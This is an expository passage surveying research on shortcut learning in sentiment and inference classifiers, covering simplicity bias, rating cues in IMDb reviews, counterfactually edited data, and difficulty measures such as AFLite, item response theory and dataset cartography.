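Training then favours whichever rule reduces error soonest. Geirhos and colleagues point to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. For a single training example, cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Training corrects the model's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only 0.01 once a shortcut has raised p to 0.99. Examples that the shortcut already handles therefore contribute little to further learning. Most of the remaining correction comes from counterexamples, where the shortcut points to the wrong label and 1 − p is close to 1. If there are few of them, the model may learn a better rule slowly or not at all.

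Networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best possible use of it. Each of the paper's artificial examples consisted of 50 numbers. A one-piece boundary on the first number separated the labels with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 numbers could separate them perfectly, but only with a six-piece boundary, because the positive and negative examples lay in seven alternating bands.

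The networks reached 100% accuracy on the test set without the first number, but only about 95% with it. Shuffling the first number among the test examples reduced their accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the others made no difference. The networks had learned only the simple feature, which made them less accurate even on in-distribution data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for the pattern behind "not bad" when a network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps.

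Results this extreme may not carry over to film reviews. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Simple and complicated evidence are also hard to separate in a review, since a model cannot interpret "not bad" without using "bad".

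Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so less often, then made the shortcut more available by magnifying it. With enough magnification, deep networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This bias grew with the number of layers, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs, showed little of it.

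A bag-of-words classifier and a deep network may therefore learn the same shortcut for different reasons. The classifier weighs cues roughly by how well they predict the label, but it cannot represent the alternative to the shortcut. The network can, but it gives too much weight to cues that are easy to extract. This explanation extrapolates to text from Hermann and colleagues' work on artificial data and images. In practice, it is also hard to separate how easily a cue can be extracted (its availability) from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

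Even a linear model can favour a shortcut early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it with probability α. The spurious feature dominates if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, meaning their numerical size in the input. If both weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to the first corrections they receive. With α = 0.85, the spurious feature gets the larger correction if it is more than 1.43 times as strong. With enough training, a linear model can still shift all its weight to the core feature, which fits every example. If training stops early, it may not get that far.

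The amount of training data also affects whether a model relies on a shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut is right 85% of the time and a better rule 95%. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.61 bits per example, compared with 0.29 for the better rule. If the better rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, it gives the shorter total message after about 3,100 examples. These figures are illustrative, but the networks that Kasetty and colleagues trained on partly artificial data did switch from simple to complex features as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can do harm if the complex feature is itself an unreliable cue.

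Simplicity bias can help in some cases. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a method that learns different features at more equal rates, on images of digits with an added spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining on large amounts of text can make linguistic features easier to extract before fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether this affects which features a model uses. To measure how hard a feature is to extract, they counted the bits needed to encode its values while a classifier learns to detect it.

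In one experiment, a small LSTM with no pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the true rule was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the LSTM learned it even when only 0.1% of the training set were counterexamples, where the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label. When the true rule was that the first and last numbers matched, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the spurious feature, the LSTM kept making mistakes even with plentiful counterexamples.

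Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences in 20 datasets, each with its own spurious cue. The models needed fewer counterexamples when the grammatical feature was easier to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another transformer. These correlations do not prove that ease of extraction was the cause. Standard bag-of-words models could not solve these tasks.

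A model may be able to extract a linguistic feature and still not use it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on data that fitted both a linguistic rule, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", and a surface rule, such as "the sentence contains 'the'", then tested it on sentences where the rules disagreed. Most of the models could learn either rule when it was the only one available. But when both were available, only the public version followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface one.

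With more pretraining, models also needed fewer counterexamples before they favoured the linguistic rule over the surface rule. The 1-billion-word models began to favour it when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples contradicted the surface rule. The 10-million- and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3% and 1%.

Models seem to need counterexamples to avoid relying on a shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. In half of these pairs the second sentence follows from the first, as it usually does in MNLI when the words match, and in the other half it does not. A model that relies only on shared words therefore scores about 50%. BERT scored 49.9% without pretraining and 62.5%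 with it, and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. MNLI has only 727 training counterexamples, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second does not follow. When Tu and colleagues removed enough counterexamples like these, most pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause such a drop.

Pretraining helped much less on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. BERT scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, and the training data may have contained too few counterexamples. Longer fine-tuning helped on both tests. BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on difficult ones kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when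 the benchmark score levels off may therefore produce a model that depends more on shortcuts.

These experiments used grammar, inference and paraphrase tasks, but pretrained models can also learn shortcuts from film reviews. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDb excerpts after planting one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, adding the name linked to the opposite sentiment to a test review cut accuracy from 77% to 44%. When 1% did, the model misclassified every test review altered this way.

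Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few components near the end of the network, which turned information about the name into evidence for a label. Copying the relevant internal signals from a run with a planted name into a run with a random name reproduced more than half of the effect. Although GPT-2 can use context, here it had learned something much like a naive Bayes weight for a name.

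In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) made adjectives such as "good" and "awful" predict the label in IMDb reviews, then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on those reviews. As they increased the share of training reviews that followed this pattern, accuracy fell on validation reviews that did not.

Larger models can also learn shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tested whether models associate certain sentence structures with certain subject areas. When those structures appeared outside their usual area, with synonyms substituted, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of tweets fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick's fell by only about 3%. Both models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

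Fine-tuning can add shortcuts to models already trained to follow instructions. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, removed the weaker components of the weight changes from fine-tuning such models. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this shrank the accuracy gap associated with a spurious cue by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The shortcut may therefore be partly separable from what the model learned about the task.

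Examples in a prompt can introduce shortcuts even when the model is not fine-tuned. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which language models tended to use spurious correlations in the examples they were given.

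## Which shortcuts models use on IMDb and SST-2

Planting an actor's name in reviews can show that a model is able to learn a shortcut, but not which shortcuts it learns from the original reviews. To find those, researchers edit real reviews and check whether the model's prediction changes, or they look for heavily weighted words in a trained model that express no opinion. The clearest example they have found on IMDb is the rating that some reviewers include in their text.

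### Ratings in the text

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) came across this cue while testing MiCE, a tool that explains a model's prediction by searching for a small edit that reverses it. MiCE blanks out the words that most affect the prediction, and a second language model fills the gaps with text suited to the opposite label. MiCE repeats this with more or fewer words blanked out to look for the smallest edit that works.

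MiCE edited reviews to change the predictions of a RoBERTa-large model that scored 95.9% on IMDb. One review praised a film's acting and characters, called it fun, and ended with "7/10". When MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" and left the praise unchanged, the prediction switched from positive to negative.

To check whether this was an isolated case, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, in which MiCE had changed at most about 5% of the words. They listed the words it removed or inserted most often relative to how common they were. When MiCE turned a positive prediction negative, the top five removals were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". The top insertions included "1" and "4" alongside "awful" and "disappointed". The model therefore treated ratings much like its strongest opinion words.

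In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) measured how often a rating in a review determines the model's prediction. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDb reviews and tested it on 100 others that contained a rating, changing the rating in three ways.

| Change to the rating | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 9% |
| Replaced by 10 minus the rating, so that 8 becomes 2 | 34% |
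| Replaced by 1 in positive reviews and by 10 in negative ones | 38% |

With only 100 reviews, the margin of error is about 6 points for the first figure and 9 or 10 for the others, but deleting a rating clearly changes fewer predictions than making it contradict the text. Without the rating, BERT made the same prediction from the rest of the review 91% of the time. When the rating contradicted the text, BERT kept its original prediction in about two thirds of the reviews, so it did not ignore the text altogether when a rating was present, as Ross and colleagues had suggested their model might.

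The reversals are also not clearly mistakes, since a rating in the text nearly always matches the label. A person who read a page of praise followed by "2/10" might also be unsure whether the review was positive.

The effect on the overall score depends on how many reviews contain a rating. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, searched IMDb for phrases such as "3 out of 10" and found them in at least 12% of reviews, spread evenly over the training and test sets and over the two labels. If deleting the rating reverses 9% of predictions on those reviews, deleting every rating in IMDb would change about

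0.12 × 0.09 = 1.1%

of all predictions. Accuracy would fall by at most 1.1 points, and by less if some of the reversals corrected errors. The estimate is rough, since 12% is a minimum and a BERT trained on all 25,000 reviews might use ratings more or less than one trained on 5,000. But ratings probably explain only about one point of a score in the nineties.

BERT uses only some of the ratings that appear in reviews. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 test reviews that BERT had labelled negative, identified the words that most influenced each prediction, and grouped reviews with similar influential words. One group consisted almost entirely of reviews with ratings, but it contained only half of the 245 such reviews in the sample. In most of the other reviews with ratings, at most one of the five most influential words was a digit.

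A rating is also harder for the simplest models to use than it looks. A bag-of-words model that splits "2/10" into "2" and "10" gets little from the "10", which appears in good and bad ratings alike. Adding pairs of neighbouring words as features would help, but BERT can read the whole expression. This shortcut may therefore benefit capable models more than simple ones.

### Names and neutral words

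Evidence on names comes mainly from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, in which Wang and Culotta trained a logistic regression on 10,662 film-review sentences. They call the dataset IMDB, but it contains the Rotten Tomatoes sentences SST-2 was built from, so the results apply more to SST-2 than to the long IMDb reviews. The model gave large positive weights to "Spielberg" and "animated" as well as to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". Annotators sorted 264 of the most heavily weighted words and judged 90, about a third, to be spurious.

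Wang and Culotta then built one group of test sentences in which the spurious word pointed to the correct label, as in a favourable sentence that names Spielberg, and another in which it pointed to the wrong label. They removed the suspect words from the model and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive sentence above a random negative one. AUC fell by about 20 points on the first group and rose by up to 20 points on the second. On both groups together it declined gradually, because the words pointed to the correct label more often than to the wrong one.

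So the model did use these words, and it scored higher because of them on data of the same kind. But Wang and Culotta chose sentences that contained the words, so the 20-point changes do not apply to the whole test set. Each word is rare. Out of more than 10,000 sentences, some of the spurious positive words each occur in about 20 positive sentences and a few negative ones.

Sorting words by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a method by Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2022) that compares which words influence models trained on different datasets, and point out that it relies on the spurious cue being absent from at least one of the datasets. Comparing IMDb with SST-2 would therefore miss a habit common to film reviewers everywhere.

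The best evidence on neutral words in IMDb comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of reviews without making unnecessary changes. Words that the crowdworkers consistently left alone presumably had little to do with the sentiment. Yet linear models trained on either the original or the rewritten reviews gave several of these words high weights, including positive weights for "romantic", "life" and "both" and negative weights for "horror", "script" and "minutes". "Horror" may predict a bad review because the dataset contains many disappointing horror films.

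Kaushik and colleagues also tested how much models can learn from only the text that the editors left unchanged. They took 1,707 original reviews, deleted every passage the editors had changed, trained models on the rest, and tested them on complete reviews. An SVM scored 57.8%, naive Bayes 59.1% and an LSTM 60.2%. These three models scored between 75% and 80% when trained on the full versions of the same reviews. BERT scored 49.2% when trained on the unchanged text, no better than guessing.

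The simpler models scored only 8 to 10 points above chance on the text that editors left unchanged. The sampling error with 488 test reviews is about 4 points, so the models did find some signal in that text. Some of the signal may have come from opinions rather than neutral text. Two editors who rewrote the same review overlapped on only about a quarter of the places they changed, so a passage one editor left alone could still contain an opinion. Even if the unchanged text was all neutral, a model that also has the opinion words probably gains less from it, since the two kinds of evidence often agree.

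### The word "love"

Some words express an opinion in some reviews but not in others. For example, a reviewer may use "love" to praise a film or only to say that its hero falls in love. In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) note that IMDb reviews containing "love" are 18.4 points more likely to be positive, and they tried to estimate how much of that difference the word itself causes.

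Their model predicts the sentiment of each review twice, once with "love" added at the front if it is missing, and once with the word hidden if it is present. The average difference between the two predictions is a first estimate of the effect. A correction then allows for other ways in which reviews with and without the word differ:

effect = average of [g(with "love") − g(without "love")] + average of α × (y − g)

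Here g is the predicted probability that the review is positive, y is the true label (1 for positive and 0 for negative), and α is a separately learned weight that serves as the correction. The estimate was 2.9 points, ranging from 2.3 to 3.4 across settings. By this estimate, most of the 18.4-point association comes from the rest of the text in reviews that mention "love".

The estimate is much less precise than that range suggests. Frees and Pollack checked their method by inserting an irrelevant word such as "artichoke" into reviews and altering labels so that the word had a known effect of 25 or 50 points in either direction. The version they later used for "love" was wrong by 5 to 13 points on average, more than the effect it found for "love". It may be more accurate for small effects, but they did not test any.

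The method also counts "beloved" and "lover" as "love", and no one would write a review that begins with a stray "love". The method assumes that reviews with and without the word are otherwise comparable, but Frees and Pollack acknowledge that their data violate this assumption. Despite these problems, the results still support a weaker claim, that the effect is probably well below 18.4 points.

That is still a problem for naive Bayes, because it bases the weight of "love" on the word's full association with the label and then adds the weights of words that tend to accompany it, counting some of the same evidence twice. The experiment does not show how much BERT or any other trained classifier relies on the word. A small effect also does not make "love" a spurious feature, since one word rarely determines the overall sentiment of a long review.

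### Edited reviews

The rewritten reviews can also be used to test more broadly whether a model notices when the sentiment of a whole review changes. Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 IMDb reviews after leaving out the longest fifth, rejected about 2% of the rewrites, and kept 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. The table gives accuracy on the original test reviews and on the rewritten ones. ELMo here is an LSTM that also receives word representations pretrained on other text.

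| Model | Trained on 1,707 originals, % | Trained on 1,707 rewrites, % | Trained on 19,000 originals, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 / 47.3 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 84.3 / 42.8 |
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 58.3 / 91.2 | 87.8 / 60.9 |
| LSTM, run in both directions | 79.3 / 55.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 86.3 / 68.0 |
| ELMo | 81.9 / 66.7 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 |
| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

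On reviews edited to reverse their sentiment, naive Bayes trained on 19,000 reviews fell from 84.3% to 42.8% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. BERT lost only 5 points. Naive Bayes fell so far because it adds up the evidence from every word, including the words the edit left unchanged. Ross and colleagues measured a sample of similar edits by people and found that they changed about 15% of a review's words. The other 85% still lean towards the old label, so they can outweigh the edited words.

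Part of these drops has causes other than reliance on spurious features, although the drops are often used to measure that reliance. To reverse a verdict in few words, the editors used constructions that may be uncommon in ordinary reviews. One edit changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic. A model that only counts words and still scores "fantastic" and "deep" as praise is misinterpreting real opinion words, not relying on a word like "horror" that expresses no opinion.

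The middle column of the table supports this. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the SVM only on rewritten reviews, it scored 91.2% on other rewrites but 58.3% on originals. It should have done better on the originals if the rewrites were just a cleaner test of sentiment. The rewrites seem to have their own regularities, such as strong words that editors use often. BERT, when trained to tell originals from rewrites, was right 77.3% of the time. Some of the drop from one set to the other is therefore what we would expect when a model is tested on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on.

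Edits can also fail to reverse a review's sentiment. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from programs that try to do this by swapping a few words. One program replaced "amazing" with "unimpressive" in a complaint that it was amazing the film-makers "had the guts to call it Wuthering Heights". The sentence was still negative after the edit, so a model that labels it negative is right, but its answer would count as an error under the dataset's label. The editors and reviewers in Kaushik and colleagues' study will have avoided many such mistakes, but probably not all.

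A comparison with human readers can rule out some of these explanations. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers rather than crowdworkers edit test examples from ten datasets, and called the edited versions of each original a contrast set. The IMDb set has 488 edited reviews, one for each original. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edits. People who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, in a sample of at least 100. These readers had all co-written the paper, but they had no obvious advantage on the edits over the originals. The edited reviews were therefore no harder to understand, and their labels were no more doubtful.

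BERT got both versions right in 77.8% of the pairs, so it made at least one error in the other 22.2%. It got 15.8% of the edits wrong and, if the 93.8% accuracy also holds for these 488 originals, 6.2% of the originals. These error rates add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs with an error, so BERT almost never got both versions wrong. Because each edit reversed the correct label, getting just one version wrong means BERT gave both the same label, and this was its usual error.

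A model that gives too much weight to the unedited text could fail this way, but that text contains both neutral words and leftover opinions. Gardner and colleagues also caution that contrast sets can only reveal failures, so a model that passes may still fail on edits nobody tested.

Tests on unedited text give better evidence that models learn unreliable cues from the original training data. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on either 3,400 original reviews or the same number of reviews, half of them rewrites, and tested both on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Models trained on the mixed set were more accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Amazon, Naive Bayes rose from 66.9% to 82.6% and BERT from 80.0% to 85.1%. The editors' style cannot explain these gains, because none of the test texts had been edited. In the mixed set, "horror" and the other words that editors leave alone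 appear equally often with both labels, so a model has to learn more from the words that change.

Models can rely less on these cues with little loss of accuracy on IMDb. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 rewrites to the 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy on rewrites rose from 88.3% to 93.9%, while its accuracy on originals stayed at 93.2%. The SVM improved from 60.9% to 76.2% on rewrites and stayed at 87.8% on originals. Naive Bayes improved only from 42.8% to 48.4% on rewrites, perhaps because it learns from counts and the originals outnumbered the rewrites by more than ten to one.

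### A test that found no shortcuts

In the most direct search for shortcuts on both benchmarks, Ravuru and Srivastava found none. They used UNMASK, the pattern-removal test they also ran on MNLI, to test the ten patterns that best predicted a label in 5,000 training examples from each dataset. On average, the odds of the associated label were about five times as high when a pattern was present as when it was absent. One IMDb pattern, "bad", "worst" or "terrible" without a preceding "not", occurred in 49% of negative reviews. On SST-2, every sentence in the validation sample with a phrase such as "not enough" or "too much" was negative, though such phrases occurred in under 1% of the negative sentences.

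Eight of the IMDb patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns had enough examples to test. A pattern counted as exploited if removing it lowered BERT's confidence in the associated label by a statistically significant amount, and by more than 3 percentage points on average. No pattern met both criteria. The average change was 0.67 points on IMDb and 0.26 on SST-2. In the same test on inference data, removing the patterns that BERT did exploit had lowered its confidence by 7 to 15 points.

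A second result suggests that BERT was not using the eight patterns as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained its final layer on IMDb data in which the patterns no longer predicted the label. If BERT had been relying on them, this should have improved its accuracy on text from other sources. Accuracy rose by about 1 point on SST-2 but fell by just under 1 point on Yelp reviews and by almost 4 on tweets.

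This is good evidence against one criticism of the benchmarks, that BERT owes its score to a handful of memorised trigger words. Ravuru and Srivastava expected to find nothing. They included sentiment as a control because reviewers use words like "superb" to express what the task measures.

The result is narrow, however, because the tests used one version of BERT, trained once, and all the patterns consisted largely of opinion words, not names, genres or ratings. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person check samples of the edits for the inference and online-comment tasks but not for the sentiment task, so some of the sentiment edits may have weakened the sentiment or left other clues in place. The result also doesn't apply to naive Bayes or the SVM, which count words. If an edit replaces "terrible" with a rarer word, these models lose most of the evidence, whereas BERT has learned from pretraining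 that the two words are similar.

The ratings result seems to conflict with this one, since a rating is also a surface pattern and BERT does use it. UNMASK may have missed it partly because ratings are equally common in positive and negative reviews. If so, the pattern "contains a rating" would not predict sentiment, and UNMASK would have discarded it. UNMASK would have kept only a pattern that separates high ratings from low ones, and the language model may never have proposed one.

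Another difference between the experiments is that the UNMASK edits kept the sentiment intact, whereas Pezeshkpour and colleagues inserted a rating that contradicted the review, which reversed 34% of BERT's predictions. When they only deleted the rating, which is closer to the UNMASK test, 9% of predictions reversed. BERT can evidently do without most individual cues in a long review, but a strong cue for the wrong sentiment can still reverse its prediction.

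### Large language models

A prompted language model does not learn from the benchmark's training labels, so it cannot learn from SST-2's training set that "Seagal" is linked to bad reviews, although it may have learned this from reviews elsewhere on the web. It can also interpret "7/10" as easily as a person can. Examples in the prompt bring back some of the risk of learning such shortcuts, as in the study by Tang and colleagues.

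Fine-tuning brings back more of this reliance on shortcuts. GPT-2 learned to rely on actors' names when Eshuijs and colleagues planted them in IMDb reviews, and a larger, more recent model learned a comparable shortcut from restaurant reviews. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B to score reviews from 0 to 4. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning a restaurant's ambiance all had scores of 3 or 4 and the rest had scores of 2 or less. The test reviews reversed this pattern, so a model that rewarded any mention of ambiance would do badly. The model fine-tuned on the skewed data was less accurate on this test than one fine-tuned on data without the pattern.

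The experiment made the shortcut unusually easy to learn. The pattern had no exceptions in the training data, and each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned, including ambiance. IMDb and SST-2 have no such topic lists, and names and genres predict their labels only loosely. The result shows that a model of this size can still learn such a shortcut in fine-tuning, but not that it would learn one from an ordinary film-review dataset.

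Wichers and colleagues also weakened the shortcut by adding an instruction to each training prompt and leaving it out at test time. The instruction told the model to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. The best such instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about an unrelated topic, such as shoe size, did much worse. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the high scores, so training does less to make the model follow the rule without it. The method also beat the alternatives when the cue was mentions of food and the prompt did not list the topics.

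## What makes a test example easy

Many test examples are easy because they contain shortcuts, such as the rating in "Saw this with my brother on Tuesday. 9/10". Others are easy because their meaning is plain, as in "A wonderful film with superb acting". Examples can also be hard for different reasons. "I can't say I didn't enjoy it" is hard because a reader has to combine two negations. Other reviews are hard because people read them differently, and some only seem hard because the label is wrong, as when "Dreadful from start to finish" is labeled "positive".

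Researchers have several ways to measure difficulty. Each one gives an example a number, but the number does not come with a reason.

### How often weak models succeed

The most direct measure of how easy an example is to classify is the share of weak models that label it correctly. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, uses this share to delete easy examples from a dataset. *WinoGrande* (2019), which presents a test of commonsense reasoning, introduced the method. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI.

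1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the training data, then set that 10% aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on one part and record its predictions on the other. Do this for 64 random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score: the share of these predictions that were correct.
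4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to 10,000 at a time, provided they score at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75.

Le Bras and colleagues' filtering cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The loss of training data explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 randomly chosen examples. Many of the deleted examples contained giveaways. Le Bras and colleagues also tested a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of what the task is supposed to require, in this case the second sentence of each pair. Its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%.

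However, human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so AFLite had also removed examples that people find easy. In one deleted pair, the first sentence describes a man in an apron smiling behind a food stand, and the second is "A man smiles." A reader can see that the second follows from the first without relying on a spurious feature. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples. The problem would probably be worse for film reviews, where a few words often make the meaning plain.

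AFLite also tends to keep examples with wrong labels. If the classifiers predict the correct label but the official label is wrong, the example gets a low predictability score and looks hard. This may partly explain the fall in human accuracy.

The result also depends on which model produces the numbers in step 1. When Le Bras and colleagues used an older network instead of RoBERTa, the filter kept 138,000 examples, and RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the filtered data. An example is therefore easy or hard only for a particular kind of model.

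### Item response theory

A success rate of 40% means one thing if the test takers are weak and another if they are strong. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its basic equation is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given test taker, a person or model, labels a given example correctly. θ is the test taker's ability, and b is the example's difficulty on the same scale. The example's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

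A test taker whose ability θ equals an example's difficulty b has a 50% chance of success. If the example's discrimination a is 1, an average test taker (θ = 0) has an 88% chance of success when b = −2 and a 12% chance when b = 2. If a is 2, the chances are 98% and 2%.

To apply the equation, a researcher collects a table of right and wrong answers and has a program find the values of θ, a and b that fit it best. The simplest version, the Rasch model, fixes a at 1. If everyone answers every question, it ranks examples in the same order as the share of wrong answers does. A fuller version adds a guessing parameter c:

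P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This suits two-way tasks, where guessing gives the right answer about half the time. The estimates of θ can also rank models on a leaderboard.

An example's difficulty, b, is high if its text is subtle or ambiguous, or if its label is wrong. Its discrimination, a, can help to tell these cases apart. More able readers are more likely to reject a wrong label, so the chance of matching that label falls as ability rises, and a is negative. The Rasch model cannot detect this because it gives every example the same a.

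### Difficulty for people and for models

*Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (Lalor, Wu and colleagues, 2017) measured the difficulty of 134 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. The researchers had 1,000 crowdworkers label each sentence and fitted the version of the equation that allows for guessing. "The stupidest, most insulting movie of 2002's first quarter" was an easy sentence, with a difficulty of −2.46. A negative sentence that calls a film "a sleepy afternoon rental" was harder, at 1.78.

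In another sentence, which scored 2.05, the reviewer suggests that no film has shown more literally that "the road to hell is paved with good intentions". The sentence reads like an insult but its official label is positive, so the crowd may have thought the meaning was clear and the label was wrong.

The scoring also made some sentences look harder than they were. Crowdworkers chose from five labels, and Lalor and colleagues counted "neutral" as positive. A "neutral" answer was therefore wrong for the "sleepy afternoon rental" sentence but correct for mild praise.

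Lalor and colleagues then trained three kinds of network on between 100 and 75,000 examples. All three did better on the sentences that people found easy. But two of them became less likely to get the hardest sentences right as the training data grew. Lalor and colleagues suggest that those sentences may be more subjective. Wrong labels would have the same effect, since a model should disagree with a wrong label more often as it improves.

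In the later paper *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), Lalor, Wu and Yu tested whether models could replace the crowd. They trained 1,000 LSTMs on different amounts of data, with some labels corrupted so that the models would vary in ability. They then fitted one Rasch model to the people's answers and another to the LSTMs'.

The rank correlation between sentences' difficulty for people and their difficulty for the LSTMs was only 0.33, or 0.39 when a more complex network replaced the LSTMs. With 134 sentences, the true figure for the LSTMs could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.47. Difficulties from two halves of the crowd had a correlation of 0.987, so noise in the human answers does not explain the low figure. On average, a sentence's rank for people differed from its rank for models by about 30 places, compared with about 45 if the rankings had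 been unrelated.

Two examples show how difficulty rankings can differ between people and LSTMs. One recommends a film only by naming the actor Anthony Hopkins. It was the 9th easiest for people but the 103rd easiest for the LSTMs, which had no obvious word of praise to use. The "sleepy afternoon rental" passage, quoted at greater length in Lalor and colleagues' later paper, begins by calling something "stultifyingly contrived". It was the 128th easiest for people and the 46th easiest for the LSTMs. Lalor and colleagues suggest that the harsh words gave the models a signal, while people found the passage as a whole fairly neutral.

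Sentences that are easy for models but hard for people are a good place to look for shortcuts. However, Lalor and colleagues studied small networks, and they expected pretrained models such as BERT to agree with people more closely.

### Training dynamics

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, measure difficulty by watching a model learn. After each pass through the training data, they record the probability that the model gives to an example's official label. If p₁, p₂, …, p_E are the probabilities after E passes, then

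confidence μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E )

Suppose a model makes five passes. Three invented examples show the main patterns.

| Probability of the official label after each pass | Confidence | Variability | Name for this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
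| 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here means only that the model wavers. The text itself may have one clear meaning.

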